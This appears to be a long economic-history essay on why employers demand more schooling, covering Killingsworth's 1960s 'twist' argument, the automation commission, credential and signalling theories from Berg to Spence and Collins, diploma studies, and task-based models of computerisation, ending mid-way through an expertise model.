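Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, gave the best-known version of the argument about skill to a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 1963. He argued that farm employment had collapsed since the war while jobs in education, health care and research had multiplied, and that these shifts, together with automation, had "twisted" the demand for labour, lowering it for poorly schooled workers and raising it for well-schooled ones. *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979) is a shortened version of his presidential address to the Industrial Relations Research Association, in which he restated the argument.

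The workforce had partly adjusted. Fewer workers had little schooling, more had a lot, and most people who left declining industries had found other jobs. But Killingsworth thought the adjustment was falling further behind, because unemployment had risen among less-educated workers while it fell among the better educated.

His twist is broader than the rising job requirements described by the literacy analogy. Even if no existing job has become harder, a farmhand replaced by a machine may find that the employers that are growing are hospitals and universities. The average job then needs more schooling because the mix of jobs has changed.

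Killingsworth supported the government's proposed tax cut but compared it to a one-legged ladder. He expected it to lower unemployment to a little under 5%. Firms would then run short of highly trained people, and prices would start to rise before employers had hired many of the least-schooled workers.

### The Council of Economic Advisers

Walter Heller, chairman of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, replied to this argument in testimony in October 1963 (*Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*, 1963). The Council accepted that economic change threw people out of work, but saw no evidence that this kind of unemployment had grown since 1945. It instead blamed "fiscal drag". As incomes rise in a recovery, a progressive tax system collects more revenue, and unless government spending grows as fast, taxes drain purchasing power and stop the recovery before everyone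 has a job.

The Council proposed a tax cut, eventually worth $13 billion, which it expected to reduce unemployment to 4%. It predicted that unemployment would fall most among teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled, because their rates were highest. It expected employers who ran short of skilled workers to train others, as they always had, thanks to the "proven capacity of a free labor market". The Council did not oppose government training programs, but thought they could do little until demand recovered. Congress was spending about $130 million a year on the main program, a hundredth of the cost of the tax cut.

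The Council relied heavily on a study that Edward Kalachek had led for Congress's Joint Economic Committee in 1961. He used data from 1948–57 to estimate how unemployment in each occupation and industry normally moved with the national rate, and then predicted each group's rate for 1960. Unemployment was lower than predicted in most of the groups he considered vulnerable to technology. Among all blue-collar workers and in all goods-producing industries, it had risen less than predicted. The Council later repeated the exercise for 1962.

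Killingsworth objected that nobody held the theory Kalachek had tested, which was that structural change had suddenly increased in mid-1957 and that demand had been adequate ever since. Kalachek's choice of 1948–57 as the baseline supports this objection. If demand had been twisting against less-schooled workers since 1945, the twist was already part of the baseline, so the study could have detected an acceleration but not a steady trend. Occupations are also a poor guide to schooling, since some manual jobs are highly skilled and some clerical ones are not. The study is better evidence against the popular fear that automation had recently speeded up than against a long-running twist.

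### The commission of 1966

The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) includes several proposals, among them a resolution for a presidential commission on automation that Senator Jacob Javits introduced in July 1963. Congress created the commission in August 1964. Its 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because IBM made them.

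In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress largely sided with the Council of Economic Advisers. It concluded that technology helped determine which people, industries and places lost jobs, while the level of demand mostly determined how many people were out of work, for how long, and how hard it was for newcomers to find a first job. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

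Part of the argument is arithmetic. If workers produce more per hour, the same output needs fewer of them. Unemployment therefore stays level only if

growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours per worker

The commission expected output per hour to rise by 2.8% a year, the labour force to grow by 1.9% and hours to fall by 0.3% to 0.4%, so output would have to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep unemployment steady. Output had grown by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and growth 0.4 points faster would have been enough to stop unemployment rising. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

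The equation holds whatever the cause of unemployment, because it leaves out whether employers can find suitable workers to produce the extra output. The commission described the labour market as a line of applicants, in which employers start with those they find most attractive and go further back only when they need more people. When there are many applicants, employers often use schooling as a convenient yardstick, whether or not the job needs it.

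The commission's evidence that strong demand reaches the back of the line was the fall in unemployment during 1965:

| Schooling | Before | After | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% | 22% |
| High school graduate | 4.8% | 4.1% | 15% |
| College graduate | 1.5% | 1.4% | 7% |

The least schooled gained the most, as the Council had predicted. They were still four times as likely to be unemployed as college graduates.

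The hiring line is another possible explanation for the evidence behind the twist. Suppose there are 100 workers, 40 of them without a high school diploma, and 95 jobs. If employers hire everyone with a diploma first, the five people left over all come from the 40, and unemployment in that group is 12.5%. Twenty years later, younger workers have replaced older ones and only 25 of the 100 lack a diploma. Five people are still unemployed, but they now make up 20% of the group without diplomas, even though no job has become harder. Two extra jobs would lower that rate to 12%.

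The share of the American labour force with a high school diploma rose from 43.3% in 1952 to 57.5% in 1965, while the share with no more than eight years of school fell from 37.9% to 23.4%. The commission thought that if the position of uneducated workers had worsened, it was mainly because educated workers had become easier to find.

Employers' demand for educated workers was probably rising, as Killingsworth claimed, even if the unemployment figures alone could not show it. If employers had preferred graduates only because graduates had become plentiful, graduates' pay advantage should have shrunk, as that of American clerks did after 1910. Goldin and Katz's later work on the skill premium shows that college graduates' pay advantage over high school graduates instead widened in the 1950s and 1960s, while the number of college graduates was growing.

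### Farm workers who moved to the cities

The commission called the loss of farm work the most profound displacement of all. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of farm owners and workers in the United States fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Mechanical cotton pickers, combine harvesters, fertilisers and insecticides helped raise farm output per hour by 5.7% a year, but total output grew by only 1.4% a year. These figures cover all farming, so cotton accounts for only part of the loss.

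In the South, cotton had employed large numbers of Black workers, few of whom had much schooling. In 1952, two-thirds of the country's non-white labour force had no more than eight years of schooling. The commission reported that some of those who left farming got an education and did well. Many others arrived in the cities with poor rural schooling and no skills that employers wanted, faced racial discrimination, and "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

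Killingsworth's *Negro Unemployment* (1966) traced what happened to Black workers in more detail. Cotton farming in the Old South was already declining in the 1930s. Black southerners had been moving north for decades, but the movement sped up after 1940, when factories were hiring for the war. Almost as many left the South in the next ten years as in the previous thirty. Farm productivity began to climb steeply only after 1947, so machines cannot explain the wartime surge, and many people probably left for better pay. Planters who lost workers to northern factories would also have had more reason to buy machines, as Ulster's linen manufacturers did when wages rose in the 1850s.

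The wartime migrants did well despite their lack of schooling. Shipyards and other war plants broke skilled jobs into repetitive tasks that an unskilled person could learn in a few days or weeks. The government paid for much of the training, because most war work was on contracts that covered the employer's costs. The armed forces took 11 million people out of the labour force, so employers could not be choosy. Black families' incomes rose sharply and kept gaining on those of white families until about 1955.

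The jobs that had drawn Black Americans north began to disappear. Manufacturing employment was about the same in early 1965 as in 1953, but with a million fewer blue-collar workers and a million more white-collar ones. The armed forces were ordering fewer trucks and tanks and more missiles and electronics. Manufacturers were also building a large share of their new plants in the South and West. By 1960, nearly two-thirds of Black Americans outside the South lived in Los Angeles or the eight largest northern cities.

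In 1948 the unemployment rate was about 60% higher for Black workers than for white workers. By 1954 it was more than twice as high, and it stayed that way. According to the 1960 census, the Black rate was three times the white rate in the North Central states, which include Chicago and Detroit, but only about 70% higher in the South. The southern rate was lower partly because many Black southerners had dirty, heavy, badly paid jobs. Black men in the South earned about half as much as Black men in the North.

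Among Black workers, unemployment was highest for high school dropouts and high school graduates rather than for the least-schooled, which suggests that a lack of schooling was not the main obstacle. The least-schooled had lower unemployment than white workers with equally little education, while Black college graduates were about three times as likely to be unemployed as white ones. The twist therefore explains less about Black unemployment, since extra schooling gave most Black workers little protection.

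Killingsworth attributed the pattern partly to the quality of schools. Black high school graduates in northern cities were several years behind white graduates on achievement tests, and many failed hiring tests that most white graduates passed easily. Better-educated Black workers were also more likely to live in the North, where factory jobs were disappearing. They looked for office work, where employers judged applicants on dress, manner and speech as well as on their diploma, and where he thought racial discrimination was more common.

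The wartime migrants and their children seem to have fared in the opposite way to the telephone operators and the girls who came after them. Many adults with almost no schooling left farming in the 1940s and found factory work. Young people who entered the same labour market in the 1960s had stayed in school longer, but 25% to 30% of Black teenagers who wanted a job could not find one. Killingsworth did not follow individual families, so he could not say how many of the unemployed were migrants, children of migrants, or from families that had long lived in the North.

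### The tax cut and the Vietnam war

Congress passed the tax cut in early 1964. A year later unemployment had fallen from 5.4% to 4.8%, which Killingsworth considered a disappointment. In testimony to a joint hearing, printed in the U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), he pointed out that teenage unemployment was still 14.5% and that the Black rate had risen from 205% to 210% of the white rate. The least-skilled workers had gained less than average. The Council had already missed its 1962 prediction of 4% unemployment by mid-1963.

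Killingsworth also told the hearing that almost all informed observers expected unemployment to be higher later in 1965. Instead, unemployment fell to 4.1% by December, and the gains that year went mainly to the least schooled. By early 1969 unemployment was 3.3%. Many economists, among them four recent presidents of the American Economic Association, concluded that ordinary fiscal and monetary policy had settled the dispute.

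In his 1979 article, Killingsworth argued that most of the fall since early 1964 had other causes:

| Cause | Reduction in the unemployment rate by 1969 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The Vietnam war took young men into the forces or full-time college | 0.9 |
| Job programmes expanded, and from 1965 statisticians counted people on them as employed | 0.5 |
| Statisticians changed other definitions in 1967 | 0.2 |
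| Everything else, including the tax cut | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.1 |

Killingsworth reasoned that without the first three effects, unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9%, almost exactly what he had told the Senate in 1963. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated the smallest of the three, but Killingsworth and his co-authors estimated the other two, which make up 1.4 of the 1.6 points.

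He was right that the tax cut did not bring unemployment down to 3.3% by itself. The changes in the definition of unemployment make the rates for 1964 and 1969 not quite comparable. Before 1965 a teenager in the Neighborhood Youth Corps, a government job scheme, would have counted as unemployed, like people on similar schemes in the 1930s. The expansion of such schemes also gave jobs to people whom private employers had passed over.

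The timing makes the 4.9% figure harder to defend. Unemployment had reached 4.1% by the end of 1965, when the United States had fewer than 200,000 troops in Vietnam, compared with over half a million in 1968. Even if job programmes had already lowered unemployment by the full 0.5 points, the rate without them would have been 4.6%. Some young men had already entered the forces or stayed in college to avoid the draft, but the war would need to have had a third of its eventual effect by that December to bring the figure up to 4.9%.

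The effect of the draft is also a problem for Killingsworth's theory. In 1964 the labour force was about 74 million, of whom 3.9 million, or 5.3%, were unemployed. If the Army had taken a million young men, 100,000 of them unemployed, and employers had left the other 900,000 jobs empty, 3.8 million of the remaining 73 million would still have been out of work, a rate of 5.2%. If employers had filled those jobs with unemployed people, the rate would have dropped to 4.0%. So a draft reduces unemployment substantially only when people without work can do the jobs the soldiers left. Some of these jobs needed little schooling, so there may still have been a shortage of suitable workers for jobs that needed more.

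The war also raised demand. According to Killingsworth, about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, which he treated as a reason not to credit the tax cut. But the Council had blamed unemployment on weak demand, and military orders add to demand just as household spending does. His evidence therefore counts against the tax cut as the main cause but supports the Council's diagnosis.

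Killingsworth's other evidence was that employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969 despite the boom. Retirement could explain much of the fall. The share of workers with no more than eight years of school was falling by about 1.2 percentage points a year in the early 1960s. If that continued while the labour force grew by 1.9% a year, their number would have dropped from roughly 17.5 million to 15 million in four years without anyone losing a job. The percentage of less-schooled men who had jobs is a better measure, and its long decline is part of the later evidence for his view.

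His warning about inflation also came partly true. The commission was already worried about rising prices in early 1966, when unemployment was 4%, and by 1969 consumer prices were rising by more than 5% a year. Shortages of skilled labour may have contributed, but so did heavy military spending without an early tax increase to pay for it.

After the war wound down, unemployment rose again, from an average of 2.8 million people in 1969 to an average of 5.7 million over the 1970s up to 1978. In July 1978 the Council's new chairman said that policy had to target specific structural problems, almost the reverse of what Heller had told the Senate. Killingsworth saw this as a belated admission, though he accepted that the totals alone did not prove him right. The 1970s also brought a severe recession, a jump in oil prices and unusually large numbers of young people and women looking for work.

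The federal government had also begun to spend heavily on the programmes that he thought it had neglected in 1963. By 1978 they cost about $12 billion a year, roughly ninety times the earlier training budget before adjusting for inflation. Unemployment that summer was 5.7%, almost the same as when he first testified. One cannot tell whether the programmes failed or prevented higher unemployment without knowing what the rate would have been without them.

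## Why employers ask for more schooling: the theories of the 1970s and their tests

In 1966 the national commission on automation remarked that employers with plenty of applicants often judge them by their schooling, whether or not the job needs it. Ivar Berg, a sociologist at Columbia University, tested how good a measure schooling was in *Education and Jobs: The Great Training Robbery* (1970), by comparing workers in the same line of work who had different amounts of it.

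In Berg's evidence, better-educated workers did not generally do better. Collins (1971), in *Functional and Conflict Theories of Educational Stratification*, lists the groups this evidence covered, including factory workers, department store clerks, secretaries, bank tellers, engineers and federal civil servants. In some of these groups, the better educated were less productive. According to an abstract of Berg's book, *Education for Jobs; The Great Training Robbery* (2009), educated workers also had higher turnover and were less satisfied in lower-skilled jobs. Berg had served in the Second World War, and according to a review, *Ivar Berg* (2009), he reminded readers that soldiers who had mostly finished their education at high school or earlier had learned to use radar and sonar.

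These comparisons have a weakness, because they cover only people who had already been hired. Suppose a firm scores applicants out of ten for schooling and out of ten for everything else, and hires those who total at least twelve. An applicant with eight for schooling needs four for the rest, and one with five needs seven. If both scores matter equally for the work, two people hired with these scores will perform equally well. A researcher who sees only the people hired will conclude that schooling makes no difference, although it does. Berg's evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that people with little schooling can do a job if they have other strengths.

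### The diploma rule at Duke Power

A year after Berg's book appeared, the US Supreme Court decided a case about Duke Power, which had never checked whether its diploma rule was useful. The company's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the station employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments.

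The company began requiring a high school diploma for the better departments in 1955, when it still barred Black workers from them. When it dropped the racial bar in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to anyone transferring out of Labor. On the day the Civil Rights Act took effect, it began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. Later that year it let existing workers without diplomas qualify by passing two tests, but it set the pass marks near the median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

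In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the company had adopted both rules without meaningful study of the work. A vice president testified that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. White employees hired before 1955 without diplomas had continued to do their jobs satisfactorily. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up almost the same share of the company's promoted white workers as of all its white workers. The Court ruled that if a requirement shuts out Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, the employer must show that it is related to the job, whatever the employer intended.

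An economist could object that the white non-graduates had at least ten years' experience, which a new recruit without a diploma would lack. The company also paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, so it may have believed the diploma was useful. But it cannot have adopted the rule because the work had become harder if nobody there had examined the work.

### Whether jobs became harder

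Human capital economists regard schooling as an investment in skills that make workers more productive. On this account, employers ask for more schooling because technology has made the work more demanding. Collins called the sociologists' version of this idea the technical-function theory and tested it step by step.

Skill requirements could rise because skilled jobs become more common or because existing jobs get harder. Collins cited an estimate that only 15% of the rise in American workers' schooling during the twentieth century came from shifts between occupations, such as the move from farms to offices, and the rest took place within job categories. He also cited Berg, who compared workers' schooling with the US Department of Labor's ratings of the skill that jobs needed in 1950 and 1960. Berg found that schooling had risen more than the ratings could justify, especially for men with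 college degrees and women with a high school diploma or some college.

Neither finding fully refutes human capital theory. An occupational category can keep its name while the work changes, as "mechanic" did between 1900 and 1960. Berg's ratings address this problem more directly, but he had to assume how many years of school each skill level required, and assuming more years would have shrunk the surplus.

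Collins also compared a national survey of employers from 1937–38 with one that he used from the San Francisco Bay Area in 1967. The table gives the percentage of employers that set each minimum:

| Type of work | High school diploma or more, 1937–38 | High school diploma or more, 1967 | College degree or more, 1937–38 | College degree or more, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
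| Semi-skilled | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled manual | 11 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerical | 67 | 71 | 3 | 0 |
| Managerial | 68 | 73 | 12 | 44 |
| Professional | 91 | 90 | 52 | 75 |

Diploma requirements spread mainly in manual work, and degree requirements in management and the professions. Unskilled labour is unlikely to have become so much harder in thirty years that it needed a diploma. Graduates had certainly become more common, with the high school graduation rate rising from about half in 1940 to 76% by 1963. The comparison between surveys probably exaggerates the increase in requirements, however, because the later survey covered only establishments with at least 100 employees in a single metropolitan area. Even in that survey, five in six employers would take an unskilled worker without a diploma.

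Despite his scepticism, Collins concluded that education contributes to productivity during the transition to mass literacy, though not much beyond it. Across countries, economic growth tended to follow the spread of elementary schooling once about 30% to 50% of children aged 7 to 14 were in school. Growth in secondary schooling came before economic growth in only 12 of 37 countries. If he was right, the spread of reading is a poor guide to later job requirements because reading was unusually useful. England's record does not fit his conclusion well, since its literacy barely rose while its factories spread.

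### Spence's signalling model

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence shows how employers could have good reason to demand schooling that teaches nothing useful. He considers an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant is. Some applicants will produce 1 and the others 2. Schooling does not change what they produce, but the less productive group finds it harder. Counting money, time and effort together, an amount y of schooling costs that group y and the more productive group y/2.

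Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, produces 2, and that everyone else produces 1, and pays them accordingly. Extra schooling beyond y* brings no more pay, and any amount short of it brings none, so applicants choose either y* or nothing. An applicant in the less productive group gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y* with it, and stays out if

1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1

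An applicant in the more productive group gets 2 − y*/2 with schooling, and acquires it if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2

Any schooling standard between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's experience then confirms the belief that applicants who meet it are more productive. The work itself does not determine where in that range the standard falls. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the more productive group get more schooling but sorts applicants no better.

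Sorting can leave everyone worse off. If the groups are equal in size and nobody goes to school, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With a standard of 1.5, the less productive group gets 1 and the more productive group gets 2 − 0.75, or 1.25. The more productive group can gain only if it is a minority. If it is a fifth of applicants, the average without sorting is 1.2, so sorting raises the more productive group slightly to 1.25 and drops everyone else to 1. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes that a free market can supply too much information, because finding out which applicants are more productive may cost more than it is worth.

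Now suppose that schooling becomes half as expensive, perhaps because the government builds colleges. It costs the less productive group y/2 and the more productive group y/4. Applicants without schooling still get 1, and the table shows what they would get with it:

| Cost of schooling | Standard | Less productive group, net of schooling | More productive group, net of schooling | Who meets the standard |
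|---|---|---|---|---|
| y and y/2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | More productive group only |
| y/2 and y/4 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.63 | Everyone |
| y/2 and y/4 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.25 | More productive group only |

When the cost of schooling falls, everyone meets the old standard, and the employer discovers that half the people paid a wage of 2 produce only 1. Spence's general rule is that if y units of schooling cost the two groups a₁y and a₂y, the standard must lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂ to separate them. With a₁ = ½ and a₂ = ¼, it must lie between 2 and 4, so the requirement has gone up although no job has changed.

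In the last row, the more productive group gets twice as much schooling as before for the same net reward. If schooling is cheaper only because taxpayers now pay half the cost, society spends twice as much to sort the same people into the same jobs.

Spence also found that a schooling requirement can persist even when it carries no information about applicants. Suppose the groups are equal in size, schooling has its original cost, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with schooling of 0.4 and 1 to anyone without it. Everyone gets the schooling because they would earn 0.5 less without it. Since nobody applies without it, the employer never learns that such a person would have been just as good. A high school diploma may have become a similar requirement once most young people had one.

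Employers may even hold equally able groups to different standards. In one of Spence's examples, men need a schooling level of 1.1 to get the higher wage and women need 1.9. An employer who judges each sex by its own past record sees both standards confirmed, even without prejudice. An outsider might conclude that women's schooling held them back, when the cause is employers' expectations.

Defenders of human capital theory have asked why firms would rely on years of expensive schooling if they could learn the same thing from a cheap test. Part of the answer may be that finishing school also shows persistence, which a test taken in an afternoon does not. Since *Griggs*, American employers have also had a legal reason to avoid tests, although the ruling applied to diplomas too. Spence left the effect of schooling on productivity out of his model to show that employers could reward schooling,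 and keep raising the amount they ask for, even without that effect. He did not claim that real schooling is useless.

### Thurow's queue and Dore's late developers

Lester Thurow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought workers compete more for places in a line for jobs than over pay. Econlib (2013) quotes his 1972 article on education and equality, which contrasts "wage competition" with "job competition". If workers compete by accepting lower wages, other people's education cannot hurt less educated workers and may help them. If pay is set by the job, employers look for the workers who will be cheapest to train, and use schooling to guess who they are. Education can then become, in Thurow's phrase, "a defensive necessity", because people stay in school longer to avoid losing their place to someone with more schooling.

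Suppose a town has 30 office jobs that pay $200 a week and 70 factory jobs that pay $100. If 30 of its 100 workers have diplomas, they all get office jobs. If the number with diplomas doubles to 60, half of them work in the factory and graduates earn $150 on average. The town's total pay is the same, and the factory can now require a diploma for some of its jobs and still fill them. The diploma is still worth having, because workers need one to get an office job.

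In Goldin and Katz's race model, the surplus graduates would instead bid down the pay of office work. American clerks' relative pay did fall after 1910, so pay is not as firmly attached to jobs as in the strict version of Thurow's theory. The employer survey of 1937–38 is also a problem for the theory. Unemployment was far higher than in 1967 and the line of applicants much longer, yet only 1% of employers demanded a diploma for unskilled work. Even with a long line, employers can raise the requirement only if enough applicants can meet it, and in the 1930s few adult labourers could.

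Ronald Dore, a British sociologist who studied Japan and other Asian countries, applied a similar idea to the developing world in *The Diploma Disease* (1976). He imagined a bus company that hires conductors with a junior secondary certificate and clerks with a senior one. Once more people hold senior certificates than there are clerical jobs, some of them apply to be conductors. The company prefers them, and before long a conductor needs a senior certificate, though the work has not changed.

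Dore argued that the later a country starts to industrialise, the more its employers rely on certificates and the faster certificates lose value. Late developers import modern offices and factories, along with the hiring rules of richer countries, while most people still live by farming. A few well-paid jobs then attract very many pupils, and schools expand faster than the jobs. He thought this also damaged teaching, because schools concentrated on examinations. Defenders of human capital theory can reply that poor countries may still gain a great deal from people who can read instructions and do sums, whatever their jobs. But that does not explain why employers ask for a higher certificate every few years for the same job on the buses.

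### Collins and status competition

Collins thought that schooling requirements mostly reflect competition between groups. People who control good jobs prefer recruits with their own manners and outlook, and a degree shows where someone acquired them. Members of an occupation also try to raise its standing and exclude outsiders by setting educational requirements and getting lawmakers to license the work. Other groups respond by sending their children to the same schools, and the people at the top then ask for more schooling. On this view, requirements rise more because schooling has grown than because the work has changed.

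He supported this with evidence that workers learn most of their skills outside school. Most skilled manual workers learned on the job, and graduates of vocational courses were no more likely to have work than high school dropouts. About 40% of engineers in the early 1950s had no degree, which suggests that managers may not need one either.

Human capital theorists reply that a firm that pays extra for manners will lose money to one that does not. That argument is stronger for a small manufacturer than for a government office, a monopoly or a licensed profession, where no cheaper rival can enter. It is also weaker when graduates are so plentiful that a firm can hire one for the same wage as a less educated worker. Collins himself accepted that technical needs matter in particular occupations.

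The accounts give different answers to the question of what employers do if schooling spreads and the jobs stay the same:

| Account | What schooling tells or gives the employer | What happens to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | A more productive worker | They rise only where graduates become cheap enough to be worth hiring |
| Signalling | Who was already more able | They rise until less able people stop meeting them |
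| Queue | Who will be cheapest to train | They rise in each job as better-schooled people move down into it |
| Status competition | Who shares the employer's culture | They rise as privileged groups try to stay ahead |

### What a diploma is worth by itself

Economists have tried to separate the value of a certificate from the value of what pupils learn while earning it. Many American states have required pupils to pass an exit exam to graduate. A pupil who passes by one mark has learned almost the same as one who fails by one mark, but only the one who passes gets a diploma. If employers rely on the diploma to judge ability, the pupil who barely passed should earn more.

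Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, made this comparison and found little evidence of such an advantage. In their working paper, Martorell and Clark (2010) used records from Florida and Texas. They could rule out earnings gains of 8% or more in each state, and gains above 5% or 6% in the two combined. The ordinary pay gap between people with and without diplomas is larger, as were earlier estimates that tried to adjust for other differences. Clark (2010), in *School qualifications*, studied pupils who had failed the exam before and retook it at the end of their last year, following them for six years after high school.

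People who just missed a diploma seem to have found jobs that paid about as well as those of people who just earned one. This is strong evidence against the idea that employers pay for the diploma itself, and it suggests that formal diploma requirements may matter less than they appear to.

Signalling could still matter in other ways. Both groups had stayed in school until the end of twelfth grade, and employers who ask about schooling may care more about that than about an exam result. The comparison also covers only weak pupils in two states, and it does not show what a college degree is worth to a bank or a law firm. The result fits human capital theory, but it also fits the view that employers quickly find out for themselves how able a young worker is. It does not show whether twelfth grade taught either group anything useful.

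An older test by Kevin Lang and David Kropp (1986), covered in LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009), looks at people whom a school law does not directly affect. If a state raises the school leaving age from 15 to 16, human capital theory gives children who already planned to stay until 17 no reason to change their plans, but signalling theory does. The children whom the law keeps in school join those who leave at 16 and make that group look less able on average. Some children who had planned to leave at 16 then stay until 17 to distinguish themselves, which affects the next group in turn. Lang and Kropp found that enrolment did rise at ages the laws did not cover.

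The most likely objection is that states raised the leaving age when schooling was becoming more popular at every age, and enrolment might have risen without the change. Compulsory schooling laws also accounted for little of the growth of American high schools, so even if they had an indirect effect, it cannot have contributed much to that growth.

### Schooling relative to other people's

If schooling helps people get jobs partly by ranking them ahead of other applicants, a degree should help less when more of their contemporaries have one. Jonathan Horowitz tested this in *Relative Education and the Advantage of a College Degree* (2018), using about 70 years of American birth cohorts and ratings of the verbal, quantitative and analytical skills that occupations use. In cohorts with more college graduates, a degree gave less of an advantage in getting cognitively demanding work, and more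 graduates ended up in less demanding jobs.

Workers' own reports are consistent with this. Issues in Science and Technology's *Schools of Dreams* cites the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, in which 30% of workers had more education than their job required. That share had grown over time.

The human capital reply is that the graduates have changed. When colleges take a third of young people instead of a tenth, the average student is probably less well prepared, and some graduates may lack the skills that demanding jobs require. The Pentagon's New Standards men read on average well below the level that their years of schooling implied, so they would have looked overeducated for many jobs that were about right for them. A graduate in an ordinary job may also do it better than someone else would. The reply explains why later graduates might do worse, but accepting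 it means accepting that a degree shows less than it once did, so an employer who wants the same skills as before may ask for a master's.

### The 150-hour rule for accountants

Legislators sometimes raise a job's schooling requirement, so economists can study the effects without having to guess whether technology caused the increase. American accountants must be licensed as certified public accountants to sign audits. For decades, most states required a bachelor's degree (about 120 credit hours), a passing score on a national exam and some experience. Florida began requiring 150 hours in 1983, and nearly all the other states followed over the next three decades, partly because the profession's association wanted them to. The extra 30 hours are about a year of college, and many states let candidates spend much of that time on subjects other than accounting.

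Because states changed their rules at different times, John Barrios could compare accountants licensed under the old and new rules. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) he found that the new rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, among both strong and weak candidates. Accountants who qualified under it did no better in the labour market than those licensed under the old rules, and left public accounting at similar rates.

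Defenders of the rule argue that accountants needed more education because tax law and accounting standards had become more complicated. That may be true, but if the extra year had taught this material, employers should have valued the new accountants more. Career records don't show how many errors an auditor misses, so they are an imperfect measure. The rule fits Collins's account, in which occupations protect their standing, better than it fits signalling, because everyone with a licence had already passed the same exam, and an employer learns more from that exam than from an unrelated course.

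The requirement has also started to come down. In 2025, with firms complaining that too few young people were entering accountancy, Ohio passed a law that lets candidates replace the fifth year of study with another year of experience, and other states adopted similar rules. The states relaxed their requirements because of a shortage of recruits, as the Army had in 1943.

### When the requirement follows technology

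A pay gap between graduates and others cannot show why a job's schooling requirement rose. In Spence's example, people who meet the requirement earn twice as much as those who do not, both before and after schooling becomes cheaper. Better evidence is how well people without the schooling do the same job, and whether the requirement rose when the work changed or when graduates became plentiful.

Technology is the likelier cause of higher schooling requirements where the new work uses something that schools teach, as it did in the chemical firms of the 1910s and in offices that needed typists. If graduates' pay advantage widens while their number grows, as happened in the 1950s and 1960s, that also suggests that employers' needs have changed.

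The spread of schooling is the more likely cause when employers raise a job's educational requirement without having examined the work, and existing staff already do the job without the added schooling. Duke Power's rule, the diplomas required for unskilled jobs in the Bay Area and the schooling required of Dore's bus conductors all fit this description. Employers can only demand a certificate that enough applicants hold, so these requirements usually rise after schooling has spread.

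The two causes can also act together. Suppose a machine replaces half the clerks in a town, and they apply for jobs as shop assistants. The shops now have more applicants, many with diplomas, and can start to require one although selling has not become harder. Technology has raised the requirement, but only by increasing the number of applicants. A shop assistant who goes back to school can then stay ahead of someone else, but the town has no more jobs than before. If selling had become harder, the same schooling might also have made the shops more productive, and they would have been worse off hiring people without it.

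## Computers and the skills jobs demand, 1980–2018

Berg and Collins could not fully settle whether jobs had become harder, because the work in an occupation can change while its name stays the same. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers had been changing jobs in this way. They treated each job as a set of tasks and asked which ones a computer could do.

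Computers follow explicit rules, so they can replace people in any task with steps that somebody can write down, such as adding up a ledger or checking whether a part is the right size. Economists call these tasks routine, although some of them are hard for people. Computers of that period could not settle a dispute with a supplier or work out why a product was selling badly, but they made people who did this kind of work more productive. When a firm buys computers, the routine part of each job shrinks, and the firm needs to hire people who can do the rest.

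Autor, Levy and Murnane found in American data from 1960 to 1998 that computers were associated with less routine work and more problem-solving within the same industry, occupation and level of education. They estimated that this shift in tasks accounts for 60% of the growth in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A study of job advertisements in three big American newspapers between 1940 and 2000 also found that the move away from routine tasks happened within occupations rather than between them, according to Equitable Growth's *New technologies, occupational tasks, and earnings inequality in the United States*.

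So at least some of the rise in schooling within occupations probably happened because the jobs came to require more skill. This is consistent with most of Collins's evidence, which ended in 1967, before computers had reached most offices.

### The expertise model

As machines took over routine tasks, the number of people in routine occupations fell, but the pay of those who remained often did not, contrary to what one would expect. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation depends on whether machines take over a job's easy tasks or its hard ones.

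Their model defines expertise as the ability to do particular tasks. They rank tasks by difficulty and assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. Some tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light goods, need no expertise. Expertise earns higher pay because it is scarce, and it is a barrier to entry because people without it cannot do the job.

They also assume that employers cannot divide a job's tasks among different people. Their example is a professional who has to keep her own travel receipts because only she knows what each expense was for. Whoever holds a job must therefore do every task in it that machines don't, so the hardest of those tasks determines who can be hired.

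Machines then take over tasks that need expertise, beginning with the easiest. Suppose people's expertise, e, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hardest task in a job has difficulty h, and machines can do every task up to difficulty m. A person can do the job if

h ≤ max(e, m)

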